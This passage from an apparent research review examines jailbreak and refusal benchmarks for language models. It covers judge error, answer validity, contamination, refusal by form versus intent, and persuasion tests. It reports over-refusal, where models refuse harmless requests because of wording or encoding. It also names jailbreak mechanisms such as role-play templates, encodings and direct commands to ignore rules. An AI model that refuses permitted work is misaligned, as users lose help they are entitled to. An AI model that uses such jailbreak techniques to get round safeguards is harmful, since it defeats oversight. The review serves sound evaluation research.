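Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models whose true jailbreak success rate is 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Suppose the judge recognises 76% of the first model's true successes and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. If the judge recognises 90% of the second model's successes and wrongly counts 30% of its failures, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks clearly less safe, but the two differ only in how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

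Published results contain larger distortions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored replies from Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so which model appears more vulnerable depends on the judge.

Repeated tries magnify a judge's errors because each failed reply is another one the judge may pass by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures would count 39.5% of requests as successes over 50 independent replies per request, even if every reply failed. Over 100 replies, the figure would be 63%. That is more than the 50% they reported for their own test with 100 replies, so one author's informal reading is important evidence that most of those successes were real. Checking a judge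 on single replies is therefore not enough if the benchmark will use it to search through hundreds.

### Whether a successful answer is correct

A reply can address the request directly, sound expert and still be wrong. In the tutoring example, the pupil may get a complete solution with a sign error in the second line. That counts as a success if the researcher is measuring the chatbot's willingness to answer, but it might not if they are measuring how useful the answer is.

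In 2024, many jailbreak papers claimed success rates close to 100%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argued that such claims were often exaggerated. It introduced a set of requests that a model can fulfil only with specific harmful information, and an automated judge that scores how useful the reply is. Earlier scoring methods considerably overstated success compared with human judgement, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable and its replies less useful. Nikolić and colleagues later measured this loss on harmless tasks with known answers, such as mathematics, where jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%.

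The StrongREJECT judge, whose instructions Nguyen and colleagues gave to Qwen3, rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and whether it refuses (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0):

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 5 for persuasiveness scores 7/8. This filters out empty replies and replies that only repeat the question. But the formula doesn't directly account for whether a reply is true, so a detailed, confident reply that is wrong can get full marks if the judge misses the error.

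Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, fluent text that the model had made up. They proposed separate checks for the content's factual accuracy, relevance and toxicity, and for whether it would work.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested whether judges notice wrong answers. They used 154 replies to harmful requests from an earlier experiment, in which models gave answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. A judge that checked correctness should have rejected nearly all of them. Five existing judging methods, all using the same underlying model, passed between 57% and 96% of the replies, with StrongREJECT passing the most. A judge given a plain instruction to assess the reply passed 57.8%, and 57.1% when it could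 also search the web.

The paper's own method splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, checks whether the steps are in a workable order and then gives an overall score. It passed 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers, which is better but still high. With a different language model and search service, the rate fell to 18.2%, so the result depends heavily on which ones are used. The test is also imperfect because nobody checked each answer after the models chose to be dishonest, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

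Wu and colleagues also compared the methods on 262 replies that people had labelled as successful or not. The StrongREJECT method agreed with the human labels most often, 92.0% of the time, and missed none of the successes, while their own method agreed 91.6% of the time. Yet the StrongREJECT method had also passed almost all the deliberately wrong answers. Perhaps the human raters couldn't easily check the facts either, or were labelling something other than correctness. High agreement with human raters does not show that a judge can recognise a wrong answer.

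Judging methods can also miss steps in the wrong order, which can make instructions fail even if each step is sensible, as when a recipe says to ice a cake before baking it. Wu and colleagues took 137 everyday how-to procedures and shuffled the steps, either into another workable order or into one that put a step before another it depends on. When the new order was unworkable, the StrongREJECT method changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the procedures it had first passed, compared with 61.0% for Wu and colleagues' own method and 81.7% for the plain judge with web search. When the new order was workable, their own method changed its verdict on 9.6% and the plain judge with web search on 13.3%.

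Finally, they applied their method to replies that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 in one dataset, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of 77 in the fourth. No independent expert settled these disagreements with the original labels. Since the method passes many wrong answers, it probably missed some here, though it may also have rejected some correct ones. Wu and colleagues also found that it can pass instructions too vague to follow. Still, it rejected about a fifth to a half of the replies in three of the four datasets, which suggests that many reported successes would not have helped an attacker.

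Another remedy is to write down beforehand what a real answer to each request must contain. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that scoring systems lacked such case-specific criteria. Wu and colleagues report that adding them reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. The criteria help judges agree on what counts, but they must themselves be correct.

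Correctness is the wrong criterion for some requests. For example, a model should refuse to write a threat against a named person, whatever the quality of the result. Wu and colleagues accept this and recommend using their check alongside tests of refusal. A benchmark could then report both how often the model complies and how often its answer would work. The second number can still understate what the model knows, because the jailbreak itself may have garbled the answer.

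### Testing knowledge without a jailbreak

Researchers can avoid that problem by testing a model's knowledge directly. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made exam questions from material in technical manuals and underground forums, covering three areas of serious crime. They put these questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the 32- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

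- On open questions, the models produced 17% to 28% of the key terms in the reference answers.
- On multiple-choice questions with four options, they scored 41% to 62%. Yan and colleagues asked each question three times with the options shuffled and counted it only if the model was right every time, so blind guessing would have scored about 2%.
- On true-or-false questions, they scored 62% to 67%, where guessing would score 50%.

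The models therefore had some knowledge of these areas but with large gaps, and they recognised a right answer much more often than they could produce one. The smallest model did about as well as GPT-4o on the open and true-or-false questions, and worse on multiple choice. The open questions are the hardest to interpret, because a model would lose marks for giving a correct answer in different words or for refusing to answer. If a model refused, its score would partly reflect its propensity. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models know.

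Yan and colleagues contrast these results with jailbreak tests in which models responded to nearly all of the harmful requests, according to a GPT-4 judge. But the tests they give as examples used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, and a different set of requests. By Chouldechova and colleagues' first requirement, the jailbreak rates and the knowledge scores aren't directly comparable, and even on the same model they would measure different things. Still, the contrast makes it hard to believe that every successful jailbreak gave the attacker sound information. A model that can supply only a quarter of the key terms when asked plainly is unlikely to supply the rest when the question is disguised.

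Planning is harder to test this way because the model must apply knowledge. Yan and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests as 150 harmless tasks with a similar structure. In one illustration, "how to destroy humanity" becomes how to eliminate pests. They argue that a model's plans for the harmless task indicate how well it could plan the harmful one. This may hold for general skills such as ordering steps and anticipating problems. The result probably overstates what the model could do if the harmful task depends on specialised facts it lacks, so it is better seen as an upper limit.

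Yan and colleagues also tested judges by replacing the facts in harmful answers with false ones, a quarter at a time, while keeping the malicious tone. They concluded that language-model judges tend to react more to toxic language than to whether the content is true, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues found using a different method. This suggests that a jailbreak can score well without either model having knowledge of the subject, if the target model imitates the style of a dangerous answer and the judge recognises that style.

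### Why stronger models make better testers

In many jailbreak tests, one language model writes the messages sent to another. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that more capable models do better in this role, and that their success correlates more strongly with their scores in social science than with those in science and engineering. They see this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive their models are.

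The correlation is consistent with greater skill at persuasion, since a model that understands psychology may be better at choosing an approach that suits a particular target. But a model that does well in a psychology examination has probably also been trained on more text about persuasion and learned more techniques by name. The examination mostly tests declarative knowledge, so its scores can't separate skill at persuasion from memorised techniques. More capable models are also better at following instructions and writing clearly, either of which would help a tester with no particular insight into its target.

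Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Suppose that exactly one of 25 techniques works on each request, and that each technique works on an equal share of requests. A weak model that knows five of them and tries all five succeeds on 20% of requests. A stronger model that knows 20 and tries all 20 succeeds on 80%. Its success rate is four times as high, although it is no better at choosing which technique to use.

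Suppose a third model has the same 20 techniques but always picks the one a request calls for. With 25 tries per request, it also succeeds on 80% of requests. With only one try, it would still succeed on 80%, while the second model, picking at random from its 20 techniques, would succeed on 4%.

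## Whether refusals extend beyond published test prompts

The model under test can also rely on a memorised technique, refusing anything that looks like a test prompt. Suppose the company with the tutoring chatbot trains it on a published list of 200 jailbreaks, most of which mention an answer key, and the chatbot then refuses all 200. It may have learned that pupils disguise requests for finished answers, which is refusal by intent. Or it may have learned to refuse any message about answer keys, which is refusal by form. In that case it will give in to a pupil with a different story and refuse a teacher who only wants to know how to format an answer key. Refusing a harmless request like the teacher's is called over-refusal.

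### How a model learns the form of a test

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A model contaminated with a mathematics test has to remember a different answer for each question, whereas in a refusal test the right response to every harmful prompt is to refuse. The model therefore only has to recognise the kind of prompt, and training on similar prompts may help it nearly as much as training on the test itself.

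Many safety tests are easy to learn in this way because they are fixed and public. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only predefined risks, for example with a fixed set of jailbreaks. They object that researchers then describe resistance to specific prompts as safety in general.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) describes training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, using publicly available safety data. SORRY-Bench, a refusal test, also draws on public collections, and 37 of its 440 basic prompts ended up in the training data by accident. The trained model almost never complied with SORRY-Bench requests. But it refused only 17.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, while the original model refused 59.0%. The 37 shared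 prompts are too few to explain the SORRY-Bench result, so the model probably learned what such prompts look like rather than memorising them.

A developer who starts from someone else's model may also inherit contamination. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some base models (models not yet trained as assistants) reproduced complete questions and reference answers from a set of 20 benchmarks. These were general benchmarks rather than safety tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no detection method covers every type of contamination and that none can certify that a test will stay clean.

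Harmful examples in safety training contain recurring words, and a model may learn to refuse because of those words rather than the harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which can signal harm in safety data but are ordinary terms in database programming.

A model could do well on AdvBench, one of the most widely used collections of harmful requests, by learning to refuse a few dozen stock phrases, because the prompts in it are so alike. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to another prompt in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used collection, also overused openly alarming words, which Golchin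 and Wetter think real attackers would avoid.

### A comparison that separates the explanations

A researcher can send a model four sets of prompts to find out why it refuses published ones. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the refusals.

| Prompts | Model remembers the items | Model reacts to the form | Model recognises the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published harmful prompts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
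| Same intent, reworded without the usual form | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Unpublished harmful prompts in the usual form | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless prompts in the usual form | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

Results on published prompts alone cannot show which explanation is right. The unpublished set distinguishes remembering items from the other two explanations, and the reworded set distinguishes recognising the intent from the other two. Only the harmless set can reveal a model that refuses everything, since that model would score perfectly on the other three sets. Real models will probably show a mixture of these behaviours, so the size of each difference between sets matters.

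Two of the sets are hard to build. A reworded prompt has to ask for the same thing as the original, because the model may be right to answer a vaguer or milder version. The unpublished prompts have to be as difficult as the published ones, and the cleanest way to ensure this would be to write 400 prompts together, publish 200 chosen at random and keep the rest private.

The evidence is limited because none of the studies below sent all four prompt sets to the same models, and most tested small open models.

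### Rewording the prompts

Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite published requests to remove their alarming language while keeping the intent, then sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On AdvBench, the average success rate was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% with the new one. On HarmBench, it was 10.55% before the rewording and 79.10% after it. The increase was similar on StrongREJECT, from 3.54% to 88.06%, although they had not used its requests when designing the rewriting.

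Differences this large are hard to explain if the models mostly refused based on the intent behind a prompt. But the rewriting changed more than single words, and the result depends on each new version being as clearly harmful as the original. The comparison also can't show whether the models memorised specific prompts or learned to refuse prompts with a certain form, since in either case they would answer the reworded ones.

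In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested much smaller changes to prompts on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one alarming but irrelevant word to the end of harmful requests raised refusals in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a synonym reduced refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

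Refusals in these models therefore depend partly on vocabulary. This effect varies widely between models, and in the least affected one, one synonym made almost no difference. The models may also have misunderstood some requests rather than reacted blindly to a word. In another experiment, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita added the words with the strongest effect to the end of harmless requests that one model almost always answered. Refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words, but in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, a mistake a person might also make.

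Ordinary tests of over-refusal score each prompt separately, so they would miss cases where a small change of wording switches a model from answering to refusing. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes looking for such cases by testing groups of paraphrases with the same intent.

### Writing new prompts

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts from a public record of real incidents involving AI. They used Kendall's τ to compare 24 models' scores on these prompts with their scores on nine published safety tests. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

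With only the seven published tests that measured whether models refused harmful requests, τ was 0.670, which means the published and new prompts ranked roughly five in six pairs of models in the same order. Whatever the models had learned from published prompts, it hadn't made these rankings meaningless. The average of all nine published tests gave τ = −0.016, but that isn't strong evidence that the published scores were worthless, because the other two tests measured whether a model's output contained harmful language.

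The ranking could stay the same even if every model did worse on new prompts. SSP-Bench is not well suited to measuring such a drop because Deniz and colleagues deliberately chose new prompts that were difficult and on which models disagreed, so a lower score may mean only that the prompts are harder. However, this selection reveals differences between models that easy tests hide. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of safe responses to new prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest, while the published tests showed a gap of only 1.1 points.

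Developers can also test models on unpublished prompts from their own users. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports tests on an anonymised sample of safety-related ChatGPT prompts, labelled as benign, malicious or dual-use (seemingly harmless but open to misuse). A newer model gave safer responses than an older one in all three categories, by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Such prompts are more realistic than a published list, but outsiders can't inspect them.

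### Harmless prompts as a control

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation across 21 open models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). If models differed only in how readily they refuse, the correlation would be negative. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but individual results show why a refusal rate alone is misleading. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal that also contains toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, with 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones.

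A stricter control gives the harmless prompts the same form as the jailbreaks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent each request in plain text and then in an encoded version, with letters replaced by lookalike characters and the result placed in a template stating that it was encoded. They call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the harm gap. A large gap means that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a gap of 0 means that it refuses both equally often.

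| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama would rank first on a benchmark of only encoded harmful prompts, because it refused 99% of them. But its harm gap fell from 82 points to 0, so its refusals of encoded text did not depend on whether the request was harmful. Qwen refused slightly fewer encoded harmful prompts but kept a gap of 61 points. Mistral's refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 1% to 63% under attack, alongside a large apparent gain in safety.

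Zhang, Xu and colleagues then sent the template with ordinary letters inside it. The template caused the loss of discrimination in two of the models, and the altered characters caused it in a third. So a model can react to a jailbreak template even when nothing in it is hidden. The size of the loss also depends on the encoding. When the encoding used mathematical bold letters instead, Llama kept a gap of 18 points, and Mistral refused everything because it couldn't read the text.

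A developer might reasonably decide to refuse all encoded text, since few ordinary users send it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on that policy, but they object that the usual score would be the same whether a model followed it or understood the requests. The usual score can also fail to show improvement. When they followed one model through successive training stages, its refusals of encoded harmful prompts went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while its harm gap grew by 26 points.

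Encoding is an extreme case because encoded text looks little like ordinary conversation. Harmless requests that use the role play and hypothetical scenarios typical of jailbreaks would be a fairer test of whether models refuse a prompt because of its form. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) drew on a set of such requests for training data and found that a model with 8 billion parameters refused them 17.5% of the time.

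### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, released the first complete version of its jailbreak test in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent each of eight open models 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The benchmark's resilience gap is the rate of unsafe responses to the rewritten prompts minus the rate for the unaltered ones.

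Four features of the design address the problems of practising on the test and learning it:

- The jailbreaks are grouped by how they work, into eight categories with 17 more specific mechanisms. This shows which kinds the test covers. The first version includes at least one mechanism from each category, though not all 17.
- The team tuned the jailbreaks on about 15 development prompts and kept these out of the results, so the scores don't reward a fit to the prompts used for tuning.
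- Models that helped to build the jailbreaks are not supposed to be tested, because the attacks would fit them unusually well.
- The exact jailbreaks, the rewritten prompts and the code are secret, as are the judge's component models and instructions.

The team broke the third rule once, by testing Qwen2.5-7B, which had helped to write one of the jailbreaks. If *R* is the model's unsafe rate over all 11 jailbreaks in the results, removing that one could lower the rate by at most (1 − *R*)/10, or 7 points if *R* were 30%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues calculate that removing it wouldn't change the model's grade. But they also used Qwen2.5-7B and two other models to choose the most successful settings for the jailbreaks, so the bias could extend beyond the one it helped to write.

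Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Violent crime had the largest gap of any type of harm, with the unsafe rate rising from 1.56% to 16.67%, though the starting figure represents only 3 of 192 responses. Jailbreaks based on role play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and those that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small alterations to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

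These figures are rough because the automated judge makes mistakes. On a set of responses labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that error rate, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. Its error rate on the benchmark must therefore have been lower, but how much lower is unknown.

Three of the five larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, that the judge may have failed to understand the responses, or that the models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Mistral's results in the encoding experiment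 show how refusal by form could produce a negative gap, and testing the models on harmless prompts rewritten with the same jailbreaks would help show whether it did so here. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say they may test for such refusals separately in future.

Secrecy stops developers from training on the exact prompts or tuning their models to the judge, and it avoids giving attackers a collection of working jailbreaks. It only partly prevents contamination, because the 264 original prompts come from a public practice set of about 12,000, and the jailbreaks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Both may have appeared in a model's training data, although not in the same combinations. MLCommons also has a private set of prompts, which it plans to use in later versions. Comparing the same models' results on the two sets would approximate the random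 split described above, provided the private prompts are equally difficult.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the altered prompts kept their original intent, recalculating the scores with another judge, or sending harmless requests in the same form. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised reviewers, and so far one member organisation has examined how the team implemented the jailbreaks. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals in biology, withholds the text of its most sensitive prompts but publishes a hash of each one, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. A researcher who later receives a prompt through approved channels can use the hash to confirm that it is the one used in the test. The hash doesn't help people without access judge whether the prompt was a good one. MLCommons could run the harmless prompts itself and publish only the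 refusal rates, which would avoid part of this problem without revealing how the jailbreaks work.

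## Explaining a technique and using it

A model can refuse a prompt because of its form without recognising what the prompt asks for. Its knowledge of a technique can be just as shallow if it can explain the technique but not use it. The most direct tests of whether models can use what they can explain involve concepts outside persuasion. For persuasion, researchers have mostly asked models multiple-choice questions about which strategy comes next.

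### Why an exam for people may not work for models

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining why exams work for people. A teacher can't check every haiku a pupil might write, so she asks what a haiku is and trusts that a pupil who answers correctly has understood. This is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. A pupil who thinks the three lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every poem.

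The paper puts this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives each relevant text a 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people hold, right or wrong. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

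Any person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. But this guarantee covers only the ways people interpret concepts (*F*ₕ). A model might define a haiku correctly and still accept poems with eight syllables in the middle line, a combination that Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would show. They call this combination potemkin understanding. They conclude that a keystone exam is valid for models if models interpret concepts in the same ways as people. A weaker condition would also be enough, that models make no mistakes that people don't make.

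Testing a model on fresh exam questions doesn't solve the problem, because exam scores don't predict how well it will do at a different task, such as writing a poem. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on the rest of the exam, but no more than that follows from the score. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce rhymes when it had to write in it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

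### What the potemkin study measured

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as analogy and slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers marked 94.2% of the definitions correct, or 211 of 224. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then counted its errors on three tasks:

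- In classification, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some examples came from recent poetry competitions and others from economics doctoral students. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- In generation, the model wrote an example under constraints, for instance one about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". For the biases, it had to illustrate two and avoid a third.
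- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

The headline failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is on a different scale from the others. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 equal to guessing:

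potemkin rate for classification = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 is double the actual error rate of 27.5%, so accuracy is 72.5%. The researchers did not double the rates for generation and editing, so models failed 40% of those tasks. On the same scale, models were better at recognising an example than at producing one. The table gives undoubled error rates, averaged over the seven models for each group of concepts.

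| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 27% | 21% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Generation | 40% | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| Editing | 34% | 42% | 29% | 40% |

The "all concepts" figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples. The biases are the closest of the three groups to persuasion techniques, and the usual order reverses for them, with models writing acceptable examples 84% of the time but classifying real posts with only about 65% accuracy. Writing an example is easier in one respect, because the model can make the bias obvious, whereas a Reddit post may contain only a hint of it. The psychologists' labels may also be noisy, as labels for persuasion techniques are. Still, the result suggests that a model could write a fluent appeal to authority on request but be much less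 reliable at finding one in someone else's text.

Generation in game theory was the hardest combination, and some of its difficulty came from the constraints. A model might have to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, and a person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. One constraint is impossible as the paper words it. It requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across both players, but in a symmetric game every payoff available to one player is also available to the other. This affects at most 7 of the 224 generated examples, so it explains few of the failures, but it shows why people as well as models need to attempt a test of this kind.

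### Whether models contradict themselves

A model that fails to use a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases (the paper doubles this to 0.22). GPT-4o did so in 32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%.

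Models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves much less often, with DeepSeek-R1 doing so in about 2% of cases and o3-mini in 1.5%. A consistent model can still be wrong, since it could make the same mistake when writing an example and when checking it. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a related weakness that researchers had reported earlier, in May 2024, when they found that GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about text and images that AI systems had generated.

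A second automated test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions of them to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. Across all nine models, the grade was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer without the test detecting it.

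Reasoning models did no better here. The failure rate was 33% for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, against 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. One possible reason is that a model that hides errors better gives itself a harder grading task. If so, part of the measured failure comes from skill at writing errors, and the rate isn't strictly a lower bound on misunderstanding.

### Objections and newer models

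*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the gap between defining a concept and using it isn't unique to models. Educational psychologists drew the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge to describe human learners, which supports this objection.

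Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In a simulation, they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it defined a concept and classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it answered ten more questions correctly, and found that longer keystones brought only modest gains. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. Someone who gets each question right 95% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

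The post also criticises the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that people who understand the concept would not make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the 40% failure rate is peculiar to models. The post's third complaint is that doubling the rates makes them look larger. This is fair for classification, where a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that models were wrong more than half the time. But the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers never doubled, and so understates those failures. Even with its lower figures, the post accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

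Two 2026 studies looked for a similar gap in newer models, though neither reran the potemkin tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) used a classic economic problem in which sellers, such as ice-cream vendors on a beach, compete by choosing where to set up. In each of five conditions, the researchers judged 27 cases for whether the model described the right strategy and whether it carried it out. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 18.5% to 33.3% of cases across the conditions, but carried it out in only one of the 135 cases. In one condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same percentage, and the researchers concluded that the gap had closed.

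The paper's table suggests otherwise. It also lists a gap for each condition, and this gap fits the other figures only if it is the share of cases in which the model described the right strategy but acted wrongly. In the condition where the two rates matched, that share was 14.8%, or 4 of 27 cases. The model must therefore have acted correctly in another 4 cases without describing the strategy correctly, and got both right in only 3. Equal averages can hide that correct descriptions and correct actions mostly occur in different cases. Both models are small versions, so this is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

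*InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests whether models can both describe and follow the step-by-step methods of well-known investors. The gap between the two skills appears in weaker models as a sharp drop in overall score between two levels of the test, and in the most advanced models as a difference between two kinds of score. The paper attributes the gap to training on text, which describes procedures but gives no practice in them. That explanation may fit newer models less well, because many of them have also learned by attempting problems and getting feedback.

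### Choosing a strategy from a list

Choosing a technique for a particular listener takes more than defining and illustrating it. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to test that choice in *PersuasiveToM*, a benchmark of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. It has 525 dialogues on 35 everyday topics, averaging about five turns each, from an existing collection written by language models. In each, one character persuades another, who at first wants something else but ends up agreeing to the proposal or considering it.

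In the paper's example, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice would rather go shopping. Some questions are about what each of them wants, believes or intends at a given point, such as whether Alice is now likely to join the tour, or which of six aims, based on Cialdini's principles, lies behind something Bob has said. Two more are about strategy. In strategy prediction, the model reads the dialogue so far and picks Bob's next strategy from four options. In strategy judgement, it is told which strategy Bob will use and decides whether that strategy is effective.

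Yu and colleagues tested eight models. Three graduate students in computer science answered the same questions for 50 of the dialogues, and their majority answer was the human baseline.

| Question | Guessing | Seven other models | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim behind the persuader's words | 16.7% | 39.9–46.0% | 46.0% | 78.0% |
| Whether the listener is likely to agree | 33.3% | 61.4–71.5% | 50.1% | 84.6% |
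| Next strategy | 25.0% | 58.9–65.5% | 73.0% | 86.8% |
| Whether the strategy is effective | 50.0% | 56.9–96.8% | 97.6% | 97.8% |

When GPT-4o was told to think step by step, its score for the next strategy rose to 77.1%. But models were much worse than people at following the listener through a whole conversation. GPT-4o answered every question about the listener's wishes correctly in 19.4% of dialogues, and in 6.6% with step-by-step thinking, compared with 61.1% for the students.

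GPT-4o correctly picked the persuader's next strategy far more often than it identified the aim behind something the persuader had already said, which would be strange if predicting a strategy depended on understanding what strategies are for. Ambiguous labels may explain part of the gap. In one question GPT-4o was marked wrong on, Bob tells someone who loves Paris that Bali offers rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o chose the option about promises and benefits, but the answer key gives the one about making an experience feel unique or scarce. Either answer is defensible, though people scored 78% with the same key.

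### Whether predicting a strategy shows understanding

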